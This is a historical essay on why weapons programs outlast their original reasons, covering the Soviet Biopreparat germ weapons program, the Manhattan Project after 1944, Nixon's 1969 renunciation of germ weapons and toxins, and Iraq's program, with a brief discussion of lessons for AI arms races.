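The 15th Directorate of the Defense Ministry funded Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff, supervised its work and coordinated it with a dozen or so military institutes. Officially, Biopreparat belonged to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but Zilinskas writes that the civilian ministries in the program were following the directorate's orders. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) coordinated the ministries. Leitenberg says that senior VPK officials, the directorate and a small circle of senior academicians kept the program going.

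Under this arrangement, few people had a reason to report bad news. Air force officers may complain about a poor bomber because they have to fly it. But the 15th Directorate existed to run germ weapons work, so an officer there who called the weapons useless would have been arguing that his own job was unnecessary.

Other ministries had smaller stakes. The agriculture ministry ran six facilities that worked on weapons against crops and livestock. The health ministry had about a dozen institutes looking for germs of military interest, the trade ministry secretly bought equipment, and the justice ministry set aside special courts for the program's legal affairs. Many of Biopreparat's nearly 40 facilities also made real medicines and veterinary products, some for export. These products hid the weapons work and gave civilian managers something to lose if the military money stopped.

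Five-year plans set the institutes' research priorities in advance. The program also had at least seven or eight standby factories, which were supposed to start production if the leadership expected a major war. Managers periodically tested equipment and facilities to keep them ready, so there was work to do even in years when nobody wanted more weapons.

Smithson describes the scientists as economically privileged but "psychologically jailed." The work gave them good pay, access to special shops and vacation spots, and a chance of awards and promotion. But they lived in closed cities missing from maps, and only a trusted few could travel abroad.

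Some scientists put their careers ahead of the program's rules. According to Domaradskij's memoir, a scientist named Anisimov moved from a military institute to a Biopreparat laboratory in 1984 and took a stolen sample with him to use for his doctorate. Tests showed where the sample had come from, and senior officials reportedly covered up the theft. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 1999, recounts the story. It also gives a somewhat higher estimate of the program's size than Smithson does.

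| Part of the program | Smithson | Issues in Science and Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | About 65,000 | About 70,000 |
| Biopreparat | About 30,000 | About 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers |
| Defense Ministry | About 15,000 | About 15,000 |
| Agriculture ministry | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |

These estimates are not independent, because both rely heavily on Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who defected in 1992, and Smithson also cites Tucker's article. Alibek was one of the few people with access to the whole program, but the CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that he exaggerated how much it produced or could produce, which is a reason to treat his staff numbers as rough too. The estimates for Biopreparat may differ partly because Smithson counts only employees who belonged to the weapons program, while the higher figure may include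 people who made ordinary medicines. It seems safe to say that the program employed tens of thousands of people.

### What the staff were allowed to know

Smithson, who has interviewed more than a hundred former Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of clearance. At the first level, a new recruit had an apparently ordinary research job but could not discuss it with scientists in neighboring laboratories. At the second, officials told scientists that their work would help defend the country against an aggressive American program. Scientists did not learn that the work was offensive until the third level, where they received an overview of some of the weapons. At the fourth, they heard about specific weapons projects and some of the connections between them. They signed secrecy papers at every level, and few ever learned about all the work even in their own institute.

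Officials also prepared cover stories, known as "legends." Problem 5, a real Soviet program to defend against germ weapons, served as a legend for the offensive one. If a local official asked about a Biopreparat institute, its managers would say that the research was defensive and therefore secret. Zilinskas found that scientists working on Problem 5, except perhaps a few institute directors, knew nothing of the offensive program.

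Despite the secrecy, many recruits noticed the guards around nearby buildings and suspected that they were working on weapons. One scientist vomited within minutes of having the suspicion confirmed. Compartmentalization kept junior scientists from proving anything. By the time scientists were senior enough to have proof, they had signed several secrecy papers, had a good deal to lose, and had nobody to tell, because censors controlled the press and the parliament approved whatever the party sent it. Many scientists objected privately but stayed because they feared what would happen if they quit.

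The KGB briefings about American germ weapons, which former scientists remembered well, made it easier to stay at Biopreparat. Scientists who knew that their work was offensive could still believe that the United States was doing the same.

### The Sverdlovsk accident

In April 1979, workers at a military institute in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a ventilation filter, and anthrax escaped. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Ten days after the accident, a district epidemiologist told hospital doctors that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. The authorities moved the patients to an empty military hospital, barred mourners from the funerals, and bulldozed or repaved large parts of the compound.

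The accident gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to reconsider the program, since it had killed their own citizens. By October a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany had published the first report of the accident, and the United States asked about it for much of the next decade. But the cover-up made the program harder to abandon openly. Soviet officials could not admit what had caused the deaths without revealing the treaty violation, and few people would have kept believing the story about the meat if they had admitted the violation.

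It is unclear what the Politburo learned about the accident in 1979. Its members may have heard a softened version. Whatever they heard, they kept the program, and Soviet officials continued to blame contaminated meat for the rest of the decade.

### Gorbachev's two policies

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. In *The Dead Hand*, Hoffman (2011) quotes him as saying in early 1986 that the country should avoid impoverishing itself further through defense spending. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the germ weapons program, which its papers called "special problems." According to Leitenberg, the proposal was to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else, and the destruction apparently didn't begin until late 1989.

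Accounts of what Gorbachev did in 1987 conflict. Smithson, citing Alibek and Tucker, says he approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan that winter to develop new weapons and build two production facilities. Zilinskas says he approved a secret decree that year to reduce the program gradually. Both could be true if Gorbachev was giving up old stockpiles while paying for newer research, which is close to what the Politburo had discussed. But neither document is public, and a billion-dollar plan is hard to reconcile with the cuts Zilinskas describes at Biopreparat's institutes. It is therefore much less certain that Gorbachev expanded the program than that he failed to end it.

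After the decree, the health ministry chose to leave the offensive program and did so fairly quickly. Its main work was public health, so it lost little by leaving. Biopreparat and the 15th Directorate had no comparable work outside the program.

In July 1989, Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, was still promoting the program. He told a Politburo commission that for each dollar spent on germ weapons, a country would have to spend $60 on chemical weapons, $800 on nuclear weapons or $2,000 on conventional ones. The figures survive because Vitaly Katayev, a former rocket designer on the Central Committee staff, wrote them down. Kalinin's comparison presented germ weapons as cheap but did not address whom the Soviet Union would use them against.

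### What leaders heard after Pasechnik defected

Pasechnik, the institute director, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the program to British intelligence. Soviet officials knew what he could reveal and began preparing for questions. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reconstructs the next few months from Katayev's papers, which contain the officials' arguments.

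In December 1989 officials decided to keep blaming natural causes for the deaths at Sverdlovsk. On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry circulated to 15 people a draft resolution that suggested telling Western governments the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later. He denied any accident at the military compound and argued that an exchange would contradict every earlier statement that the Soviet Union had never had germ weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the language Yazov had objected to. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that he had "no right to disclose" information on the subject.

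The earlier lies helped protect the program. Yazov could defend it without claiming that the weapons were useful, simply by pointing out that telling the truth would expose fifteen years of false statements. Many of the people deciding what to say had helped make those statements.

The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on May 14, 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev the letter he had requested about the program. Hoffman calls the letter's account highly selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreign governments.

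So Gorbachev was only partly deceived. Hoffman considers his role before the letter unclear. After it, Gorbachev at least knew that the program existed, and Leitenberg says that Politburo documents prove this "with absolute certainty." Yet in June 1990 Gorbachev told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that the country had facilities "working in this field, but not quite in this direction." That August, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons." A group of officials had met twice in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's talking points. When Baker described a colossal program to Gorbachev in March 1991, Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy.

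Hoffman lists nine possible reasons why Gorbachev didn't stop the program. Some make him a victim of his officials, who said the Americans still had a program, and of the military, which promised a shutdown and did not carry it out. Others make him a willing participant who may have wanted something in reserve against American missile defense. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed him or Shevardnadze about the program. In those months Gorbachev also faced other emergencies, as the Soviet alliance was dissolving, food was short and the Baltic republics were demanding independence. The simplest reading, which would explain both the cuts and the lies, is that he preferred a smaller program but would not fight the military over it, particularly once he depended on hard-liners to stay in power.

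After long negotiations, American and British experts first visited the program's facilities in January 1991 and came away more suspicious than before.

### Yeltsin's order

Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, had less reason than Gorbachev to keep denying the program. Under American pressure, he publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program and that it had continued until March 1992. In April he ordered it to stop. He also promised American and British leaders that he would dismiss the military officials who had run it.

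He never dismissed the officials who had advised him in January to continue the program, and they were still in their posts when it was time to dismantle it. The Spectator (1993) obtained a private letter of August 24, 1992, in which the British and American foreign ministers told their Russian counterpart that they were still very concerned. The magazine also reported evidence that the government did not fully control Biopreparat.

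In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into the Defense Ministry's germ weapons facilities. Russian negotiators then argued over the terms until the talks collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg blames Yeltsin's indifference. He thinks Yeltsin assumed a decree would be enough and lost interest when it wasn't, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. Officials didn't need to deceive Yeltsin, because he wasn't checking on them.

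Lack of money did more than the decree to shrink the civilian side of the program. Funding cuts in 1991 had already largely halted work on the newest weapons before production began. Vector, a large virus research center in Siberia, lost about 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994. The institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54 percent of its employees between 1990 and 1996. In March 1992 Domaradskij, who had proposed the new research in 1975, was desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow but, by his own account, received no reply.

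Western governments and companies then helped former weapons scientists move into other careers. An international center in Moscow paid them about $400 to $700 a month for peaceful research, at a time when even senior scientists earned an average of $100 a month and often went unpaid. American and European aid also opened the Biopreparat and agricultural institutes to outsiders, who confirmed that the institutes had moved to civilian work. The three main military institutes, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), had remained under Defense Ministry control throughout and did not open.

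### The Russian institutes today

Those three institutes were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014, when Leitenberg said there was no way to know what they were doing. In 2012, Vladimir Putin had included "genetic" weapons in a list of technologies that the Defense Ministry should develop, and he never explained the remark. In 2016, when Russian officials were again denying that the old offensive program had existed, Zilinskas warned that Russia might use what remained of it to start a new one.

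The US State Department assessed in 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive program in violation of the BWC. Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed that year's compliance report as "information noise" without conclusive evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The State Department (2025) reviewed Russia's compliance again in its April report, along with that of China, North Korea and Iran. In June 2026, Russia's Defense Ministry said that newly released American documents showed Ukraine had violated the treaty, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026).

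In 2024 The Washington Post published satellite images of new construction at Sergiyev Posad. Such images are weak evidence of a weapons program because, as Smithson explains, a germ weapons laboratory looks much like any other laboratory from the outside and is hard to identify even from the inside. Russia could remove some of the doubt by admitting inspectors.

The secrecy extends to public health laboratories. The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026) describes how a 28-year-old researcher at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk died of an unidentified infection. Officials deny that anyone broke safety rules, and outsiders can't easily check this. The institute belongs to a network whose main task in Soviet times was to defend against disease, and no public evidence connects the death to weapons.

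### The five questions after 1975

The proposals that historians can trace in these years came from people inside the program. Domaradskij proposed the new research in 1975, and Kalinin made the case for low cost in 1989. War planners may also have made requests, but any records of such requests are still secret.

Some kind of plan for using the weapons eventually existed. Alibek said that in 1989 he and the general in charge of the 15th Directorate updated a list that assigned germs to strategic or battlefield roles. Planners had therefore written an earlier version, possibly years before. Alibek also described missiles for attacking American cities, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. In 2011, Hoffman still counted the targets, the delivery systems and the military doctrine among the unknowns.

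Soviet effort on biological weapons followed the foreign threat only loosely. The General Staff had become less worried about China by the late 1970s, but the program kept expanding. Tension with the United States rose in the early 1980s, so deterrence can explain some of the growth in those years. Leaders may also have overestimated the danger. Katayev recalled that the KGB overestimated threats because its worst fear was underestimating one. But when relations improved after 1985, the stockpiles remained for about four more years.

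There was almost no independent review. The closest thing to it in Katayev's papers is a Foreign Ministry draft from January 1990, which lasted six days. In it, the ministry proposed a little more openness but did not question whether the country needed the weapons.

The collapse of the Soviet economy did more to end the program than foreign pressure and two leaders' orders did. This fits the capacity explanation for Biopreparat, whose scientists left when their pay stopped. But it doesn't explain why the military institutes stayed closed to outsiders through the same shortages. Their commanders had kept their posts, and no president had forced them to let anyone in.

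## Two American programs whose reasons weakened: the atomic bomb in 1944 and germ weapons in 1969

During the Second World War the United States began work on an atomic bomb and on germ weapons, partly because officials feared that Germany was ahead in both. By the end of 1944 they had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but they went on to build one anyway. The germ weapons program lasted until 1969, when President Nixon decided that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads didn't need it.

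Historians can study both decisions more closely than the Soviet decision on Biopreparat because most of the American papers are open. Zilinskas points out that these include the papers that explain why Nixon gave up germ weapons.

### The German threat disappears

In August 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved a serious research effort in October 1941, and in mid-1942 he brought in the Army to build the factories. Several countries did atomic research during the war, but only the United States went on to production. General Leslie Groves ran the resulting Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion.

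Germany made the opposite choice in June 1942. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022), an essay that uses this history to warn about AI, gives three reasons. German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other arms production needed the materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, could not guarantee that a chain reaction wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

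The Americans knew none of this, and Heisenberg's reputation worried them. Groves ordered an intelligence operation, the Alsos mission, to find out how far the Germans had got. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

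Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, heard the news even earlier. He had come with a British team to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled that the team's leader, James Chadwick, told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. When the interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, questioned the date, Rotblat insisted on it. Rotblat had joined only because he feared a German bomb, so he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

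Rotblat already had doubts. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words, and in the 1989 interview he recalled Groves mentioning this as one purpose of the project. The gist is believable, because Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he regarded Russia as the enemy and ran the project on that basis.

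When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and produced a file as evidence. Rotblat showed that agents had invented the incriminating conversations in it. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat told his colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

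No other scientist is known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Rotblat asked several why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations were correct. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work. This account is Rotblat's impression of his colleagues, based partly on conversations years later.

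Most of the other scientists at Los Alamos also knew less than Rotblat did. A reader of Belfield's essay argued that they all had the information he acted on, but the 1989 interview suggests otherwise. Chadwick had unusually good access to intelligence and shared some of it with Rotblat, and Sherwin believed that the Alsos findings reached Los Alamos much later. Compartmentalization kept many scientists from learning that their main reason for building the bomb no longer applied.

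### Did the work speed up?

Work at Los Alamos accelerated after the German threat faded. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that his staff never worked harder to speed things up than between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima. Accounts often say that the whole project accelerated, but its total workforce had peaked in the summer of 1944, when crews were still building the giant factories and spending had already reached $100 million a month.

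Officials did not slow down. According to the U.S. Army's official history (1957), by the end of 1944 planners had listed possible targets in Japan and a B-29 squadron had trained to drop the bomb.

### Groves, Congress and the money already spent

Bureaucratic momentum could explain this. Groves ran a huge organization and had one job, to deliver a bomb. The summary of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert S. Norris' Interview (2013)*, a conversation with Groves's biographer, credits Groves's energy and determination for the project's incredible pace. Someone with that job was unlikely to ask whether the country still needed the weapon.

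His superiors had to worry about Congress. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, describes the problem in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). He had been asking House subcommittees for money in closed sessions while refusing to say what it was for. But the project employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents. The War Department had already turned away a Senate committee, chaired by Harry Truman, that wanted to visit the plant in Washington State.

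In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more about the project. Patterson proposed showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and letting two senators and two representatives tour the main sites. He thought the figures would satisfy Engel "for the time being." A few days later James Byrnes, who directed the government's war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face relentless investigation.

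Officials therefore had a personal reason to finish the bomb and show what the money had bought. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because neither Patterson nor Byrnes recommended finishing it for that reason, and the House subcommittee had not opposed the latest request for funds. Fear of Congress seems to explain the secrecy and the hurry better than it explains the decision to continue.

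The money already spent doesn't prove much either. Patterson told the subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. If the final bill was about $2 billion, the choice in early 1945 was whether to spend another $800 million on a weapon that might be ready that summer. A planner who ignored the sunk cost could still have said yes if the weapon had a use.

### Japan and the Soviet Union

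American officials were considering Japan as a target well before Alsos. In May 1943 the committee supervising the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, named Japan as the target in a secret memo, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Goudsmit reached his conclusion about Germany two months later.

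The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual change from building a deterrent against Germany to building a first-strike weapon for use on Japan. He thinks Szilard and others seemed to change their minds about the bomb because the government had adopted a new aim while they kept the original one.

The war with Japan gave the government a serious reason to continue. In the winter of 1944, Japan was still fighting and the toll of an invasion was unknown, so a weapon that might end the war sooner was worth having. Plans in the spring of 1945 called for an invasion of the southern island of Kyushu in November and a larger landing on Honshu five months later. Several admirals believed that a blockade and bombing would be enough. Historians still argue over whether the atomic bomb was needed, but their dispute is about its use in August 1945.

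The Soviet Union was a longer-term reason to continue the program. At the September 1944 meeting, Roosevelt and Churchill also rejected the physicist Niels Bohr's proposal for international control of atomic weapons. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, told his superiors that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons after the war. Two days later, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman, the new president, that no other nation could catch up for some years but the lead would not last forever.

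Groves is a less reliable witness here than Stimson, because a lasting rival would also give his organization a reason to continue. But he was right that a rivalry was coming.

Leaders thus had good reasons to continue, though there is little sign that they weighed them. Stimson later wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard Roosevelt or any other responsible official suggest that the United States should not use atomic weapons in the war. Continuing the program was strategically rational in late 1944, but the program might well have continued even if it had not been.

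### Belfield's warning about imagined races

Belfield considers the Manhattan Project a mistaken "sprint", his term for a crash program on the scale of about 0.4 percent of national income in its peak year. He argues that the United States would not have sprinted without the scientists' fear of Hitler, and that the bomb might then have arrived about a decade later. Stalin would have been dead by then, and international control might have had a better chance.

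His other main example is the "missile gap." In the late 1950s American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four. The United States had about forty at the time and kept building more.

Belfield fears that AI experts will repeat this mistake. They might come to believe that China is close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and call for an American crash program, which would cost about $84 billion a year at the same share of national income. If China was not sprinting, the program would mainly bring a dangerous technology forward. He advises experts to make sure that a rival really is racing, to be wary of demands for secrecy, and to remember that a sprint can't succeed without their help.

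Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One was that it judged the physicists with hindsight, when a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that they were right to guard against it. Belfield agrees that they were arguably right given what they knew. But he replies that accurate information would have been very valuable in 1942, and that learning the truth in 1944 and 1961 did not stop either buildup.

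The other objection was that Belfield chose cases that fit his argument. He accepts that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not measured how often such mistakes happen. Governments also underestimate their rivals. According to Houghton, American experts generally thought the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in 1949. A similar warning about races in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) added that not all sprints are mistaken.

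The estimate of a decade's delay is a guess about what would have happened without the project. The history also suggests that good intelligence does less to stop a program than Belfield hopes. A false belief about Germany helps explain why the Manhattan Project began, but by the time anyone could disprove that belief, the project no longer depended on it. If military AI programs follow the same pattern, showing that one rival is far behind will do little to stop them once officials have found another reason to continue.

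### How Nixon reviewed germ weapons

In a reply to a reader, Belfield says that the Soviet germ weapons program had a powerful military and industrial lobby behind it and that the opposite happened in the United States. But the American program also had a research center at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a production plant in Arkansas and a stockpile to defend. Officials under President Kennedy had wanted such weapons for wars too small to justify nuclear ones, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, estimated that a full range of chemical and biological weapons would cost $4 billion.

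The program had not failed technically, either. Nixon ended it just as it reached fruition after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Its political trouble began with chemical weapons. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Critics at home and at the United Nations were also attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. On April 30, 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy, and Kissinger ordered one on May 28.

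Kissinger wanted options with arguments for and against each, which made it harder for the agencies to settle on a compromise before Nixon saw the issue. An interagency committee ran the study. Intelligence analysts examined foreign programs, the Pentagon considered military uses, and the State Department handled diplomatic questions.

| Participant | Position on germ weapons | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
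| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Keep an offensive capability | The country might need to retaliate, and could not quickly rebuild what it gave up |
| Laird and his civilian staff | End the offensive program | The weapons had little military value and a high political cost |
| State Department and the arms control agency | End the offensive program | Renunciation would help diplomacy and arms control |
| President's science advisers | End the offensive program and destroy the stocks | The effects were hard to predict or control, and defensive research was enough |

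The CIA's contribution was mainly an estimate of what other countries had, and it knew little for certain about Soviet germ weapons.

Scientists outside the government had influence through Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped organize a petition on chemical and biological weapons that over 5,000 scientists signed. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, ran into him at an airport and consulted him. Meselson argued that germ weapons added nothing to the security of a country with nuclear weapons, and that by perfecting them the United States would show poorer countries how to kill many people cheaply.

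Meselson's argument was about American security, so officials who did not care about disarmament could accept it. His access to Kissinger also mattered. The petition sent to President Johnson's White House in 1967 had not ended the program.

The National Security Council discussed the options on November 18, and only the Joint Chiefs opposed ending the offensive program. Nixon announced his decision a week later. He allowed research on defenses to continue, although the Nixon Foundation says he stopped all research. He also kept chemical weapons for retaliation and did not give up tear gas or herbicides.

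### The separate decision on toxins

Nixon's announcement left out toxins, poisons that living things produce. Toxins are not alive and don't spread from person to person, so the Army could argue that they were chemical weapons and keep making them. Critics pointed out that the factories would look the same as before and that the president's promise would seem empty.

On December 31 Kissinger ordered a second review, on whether the United States should keep all toxins, keep only those that chemists could make without living organisms, or give them all up. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them all. The State Department and the president's science adviser wanted to give them up, and Meselson sent Kissinger a paper making the same case. On February 14, 1970, Nixon renounced toxins, however they were made.

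This second decision suggests how programs survive. The Army accepted the president's order, then found a category the order did not cover. The Army lost because the White House returned to the question within weeks, while officials and reporters were still paying attention.

### Why the germ program lost

The best strategic argument against germ weapons was that the United States already had nuclear ones. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. But this argument had been reasonable since at least the 1950s, so it does not explain why the program lasted until 1969. The program had grown in the early 1960s, when the nuclear arsenal was already enormous.

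In 1969 a new administration examined the germ weapons program closely and heard from people with no stake in it. Civilian analysts in the Pentagon could question the military's claims, and the science advisers could question its technical assumptions. Soviet leaders, by contrast, had heard about germ weapons mainly from people who wanted to build them.

The program also had weak sponsors. It was based mainly in the Army's Chemical Corps, a small branch with little influence. Officers could build careers on bombers or submarines, but few senior officers owed theirs to germ weapons. The Joint Chiefs objected to Nixon's decision but did not make it a major fight. They had larger concerns in Vietnam, and they kept the chemical weapons that mattered more to them.

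After deciding to give up germ weapons, Nixon turned Fort Detrick's laboratories over to cancer research. The new work probably made the decision easier to carry out, but it came too late to explain why he made it.

### What the CIA kept

The Army stored a small supply of toxins for the CIA at Fort Detrick. After Nixon's order, agency officials drafted a memo proposing to move the toxins to a private laboratory. Richard Helms, the agency's director, later testified that he had told his staff to destroy them, but he had given the order only verbally. Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in an agency laboratory in Washington, including some that had belonged to the Army.

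CIA officers found the toxin in 1975, and a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church made the case public that September. By then the Biological Weapons Convention was in force, and the United States had ratified it. Gordon testified that he had understood the president's order to apply to the Defense Department. He also thought the toxin was valuable for research and had been hard to produce.

The amount was too small for a war but enough to kill thousands of people. The agency had no production line and no plan to build one, so the find did not show that the offensive program had secretly survived. The case shows how much a presidential order depends on someone checking that officials have followed it. One employee who thought the order did not apply to him defeated it for five years, because secrecy meant hardly anyone else knew what he had.

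### The five questions for both programs

Scientists proposed the atomic bomb, as they did Biopreparat, but Szilard and Einstein had no weapons laboratory to protect. In this case scientists really were the first to see a danger. Szilard had kept his idea for a nuclear chain reaction secret for six years because he feared what others would do with it. The push for American germ weapons came more from civilians in the War Department, who asked scientists in 1941 whether the enemy could use disease as a weapon.

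Neither program began with a detailed plan for use. Officials always assumed they would use the atomic bomb, but secrecy kept it out of the military's strategic planning. According to the U.S. Army history, one brigadier general who innocently suggested looking into atomic energy came under intensive investigation. American policy at first allowed the use of germ weapons only in retaliation. In 1956, more than a decade after the program began, a new policy let the president order their use in a general war even if the enemy had not used them. The organizational explanation would predict this kind of expansion in doctrine long after a weapon exists.

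The United States did not reduce its effort on the bomb as the German threat declined, although the war with Japan can account for that. Support for germ weapons grew during the Korean War and the tensions of the Kennedy years, which fits deterrence logic. Nixon's decision to give them up fits less well, because he made it without knowing what the Soviet Union had. He thought nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack in any case.

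The two programs differed most in how leaders reviewed them. In his March 1945 warning to Roosevelt, Byrnes said that even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit failure, and he suggested a review by scientists who had no part in it. The review never took place. When Roosevelt raised a similar suggestion with Stimson on March 15, Stimson answered with a list of the distinguished scientists already working on the bomb, including four Nobel Prize winners. The list was good evidence that the bomb would work, but it relied on the people building it and did not address whether the country still needed one.

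The government did set up a committee that spring to advise on the bomb's use. Its members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the project from the start, and the four physicists on its scientific panel also worked on the project. Oppenheimer, one of the four, later said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation." In a poll of more than 150 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, about two-thirds preferred to demonstrate the bomb first. The panel saw no practical way to end the war with a demonstration.

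The war with Japan and rivalry with the Soviet Union kept the bomb program going after its original reason had gone, and momentum made it unlikely that anyone would ask whether those reasons were enough. A new administration ended the germ program, as Sagan's domestic politics model would predict, but on strategic grounds. Money and skill do not explain the different outcomes, because the United States had the means to build both weapons. Capacity does help explain why only the United States finished an atomic bomb during the war, since Germany, with fewer resources to spare, had decided not to try.

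## Smaller secret programs: Iraq and South Africa

The Soviet germ weapons program, with tens of thousands of staff, was an outlier. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries that have organized such programs since 1900. The number running at the same time peaked at no more than ten, in the late 1970s. Most programs had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon.

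A program that small has no production lines to keep busy and few jobs to protect, so the contractor pressures Kurth described hardly apply. If organizational pressures matter at all, they must act through a handful of people with access to the leadership.

### Advisers without a war plan

Cross and Carus find that scientific advisers were decisive in winning approval for some programs, often through networks of committees. Their examples include Frederick Banting in Canada and Britain, Shiro Ishii in Japan and George Merck in the United States. These men understood that germs could in theory become weapons but had only vague ideas about how an army would use them. In some cases, people looked for a military purpose only after the program had begun.

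The American program is a disputed example. Cross and Carus write that officials accepted poorly sourced reports of German germ weapons to justify a program they already wanted. But they also describe the Allied programs as a means of retaliating against feared German use. Both motives were probably present, and the documents don't settle which came first.

Although advisers had influence, Cross and Carus judge that how useful leaders thought germ weapons would be has probably mattered most. Their main evidence is that almost nobody has used these weapons in war, and Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale case. Cross and Carus also think governments gladly signed a treaty against weapons they considered nearly useless. Both findings can be true if advisers explain why some programs began, and leaders' doubts about the weapons' usefulness explain why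 most stayed small and ended.

Rare use is imperfect evidence, though. A state may never use a weapon it keeps for retaliation, and most programs since 1945 have belonged to intelligence and security services that wanted to kill individuals, sometimes in ways nobody would notice.

A few programs ran without the leader's approval, or possibly without his knowledge. The SS, the Nazi Party's own security and military force, worked on offensive germ weapons although Hitler had explicitly forbidden it. Mussolini eventually supported Italy's program, but historians can't tell whether he knew about it at the start. The SS case is a problem for Krasner's argument that officials depend on the leader, because few leaders have had more power over their subordinates than Hitler, though it doesn't show that such defiance is common.

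### Saddam Hussein's enemies

Smithson estimates that Iraq's germ weapons program employed about 500 people, which made it large by the usual standard. Early work was faltering by the late 1970s. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor at Osirak, and Iraqi leaders turned to germ weapons as an alternative. They believed that Israel had been working on such weapons since 1948. In 1981, Saddam predicted that Baghdad would be attacked with chemical, atomic and germ weapons.

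Saddam Hussein considered Iran the greater enemy. Iraq was already at war with Iran, and in August 1983 it began using chemical weapons against Iranian mass infantry attacks. It restarted its germ weapons program the same year. Saddam later credited chemical weapons with winning the war, and their apparent success encouraged more work on germ weapons.

In 1984 he explained his idea of deterrence to his officers. He said that bombing an enemy might achieve 40 percent of the desired effect, while repeatedly threatening to bomb him would achieve 60 percent, so he questioned the need for bombing.

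Deterrence explains Iraq's program much better than it explains Biopreparat. Israel had just bombed Saddam's reactor and he was at war with Iran, whereas the Soviet Union's main rival, the United States, had just given up biological weapons. Iraq also had battlefield experience with chemical weapons.

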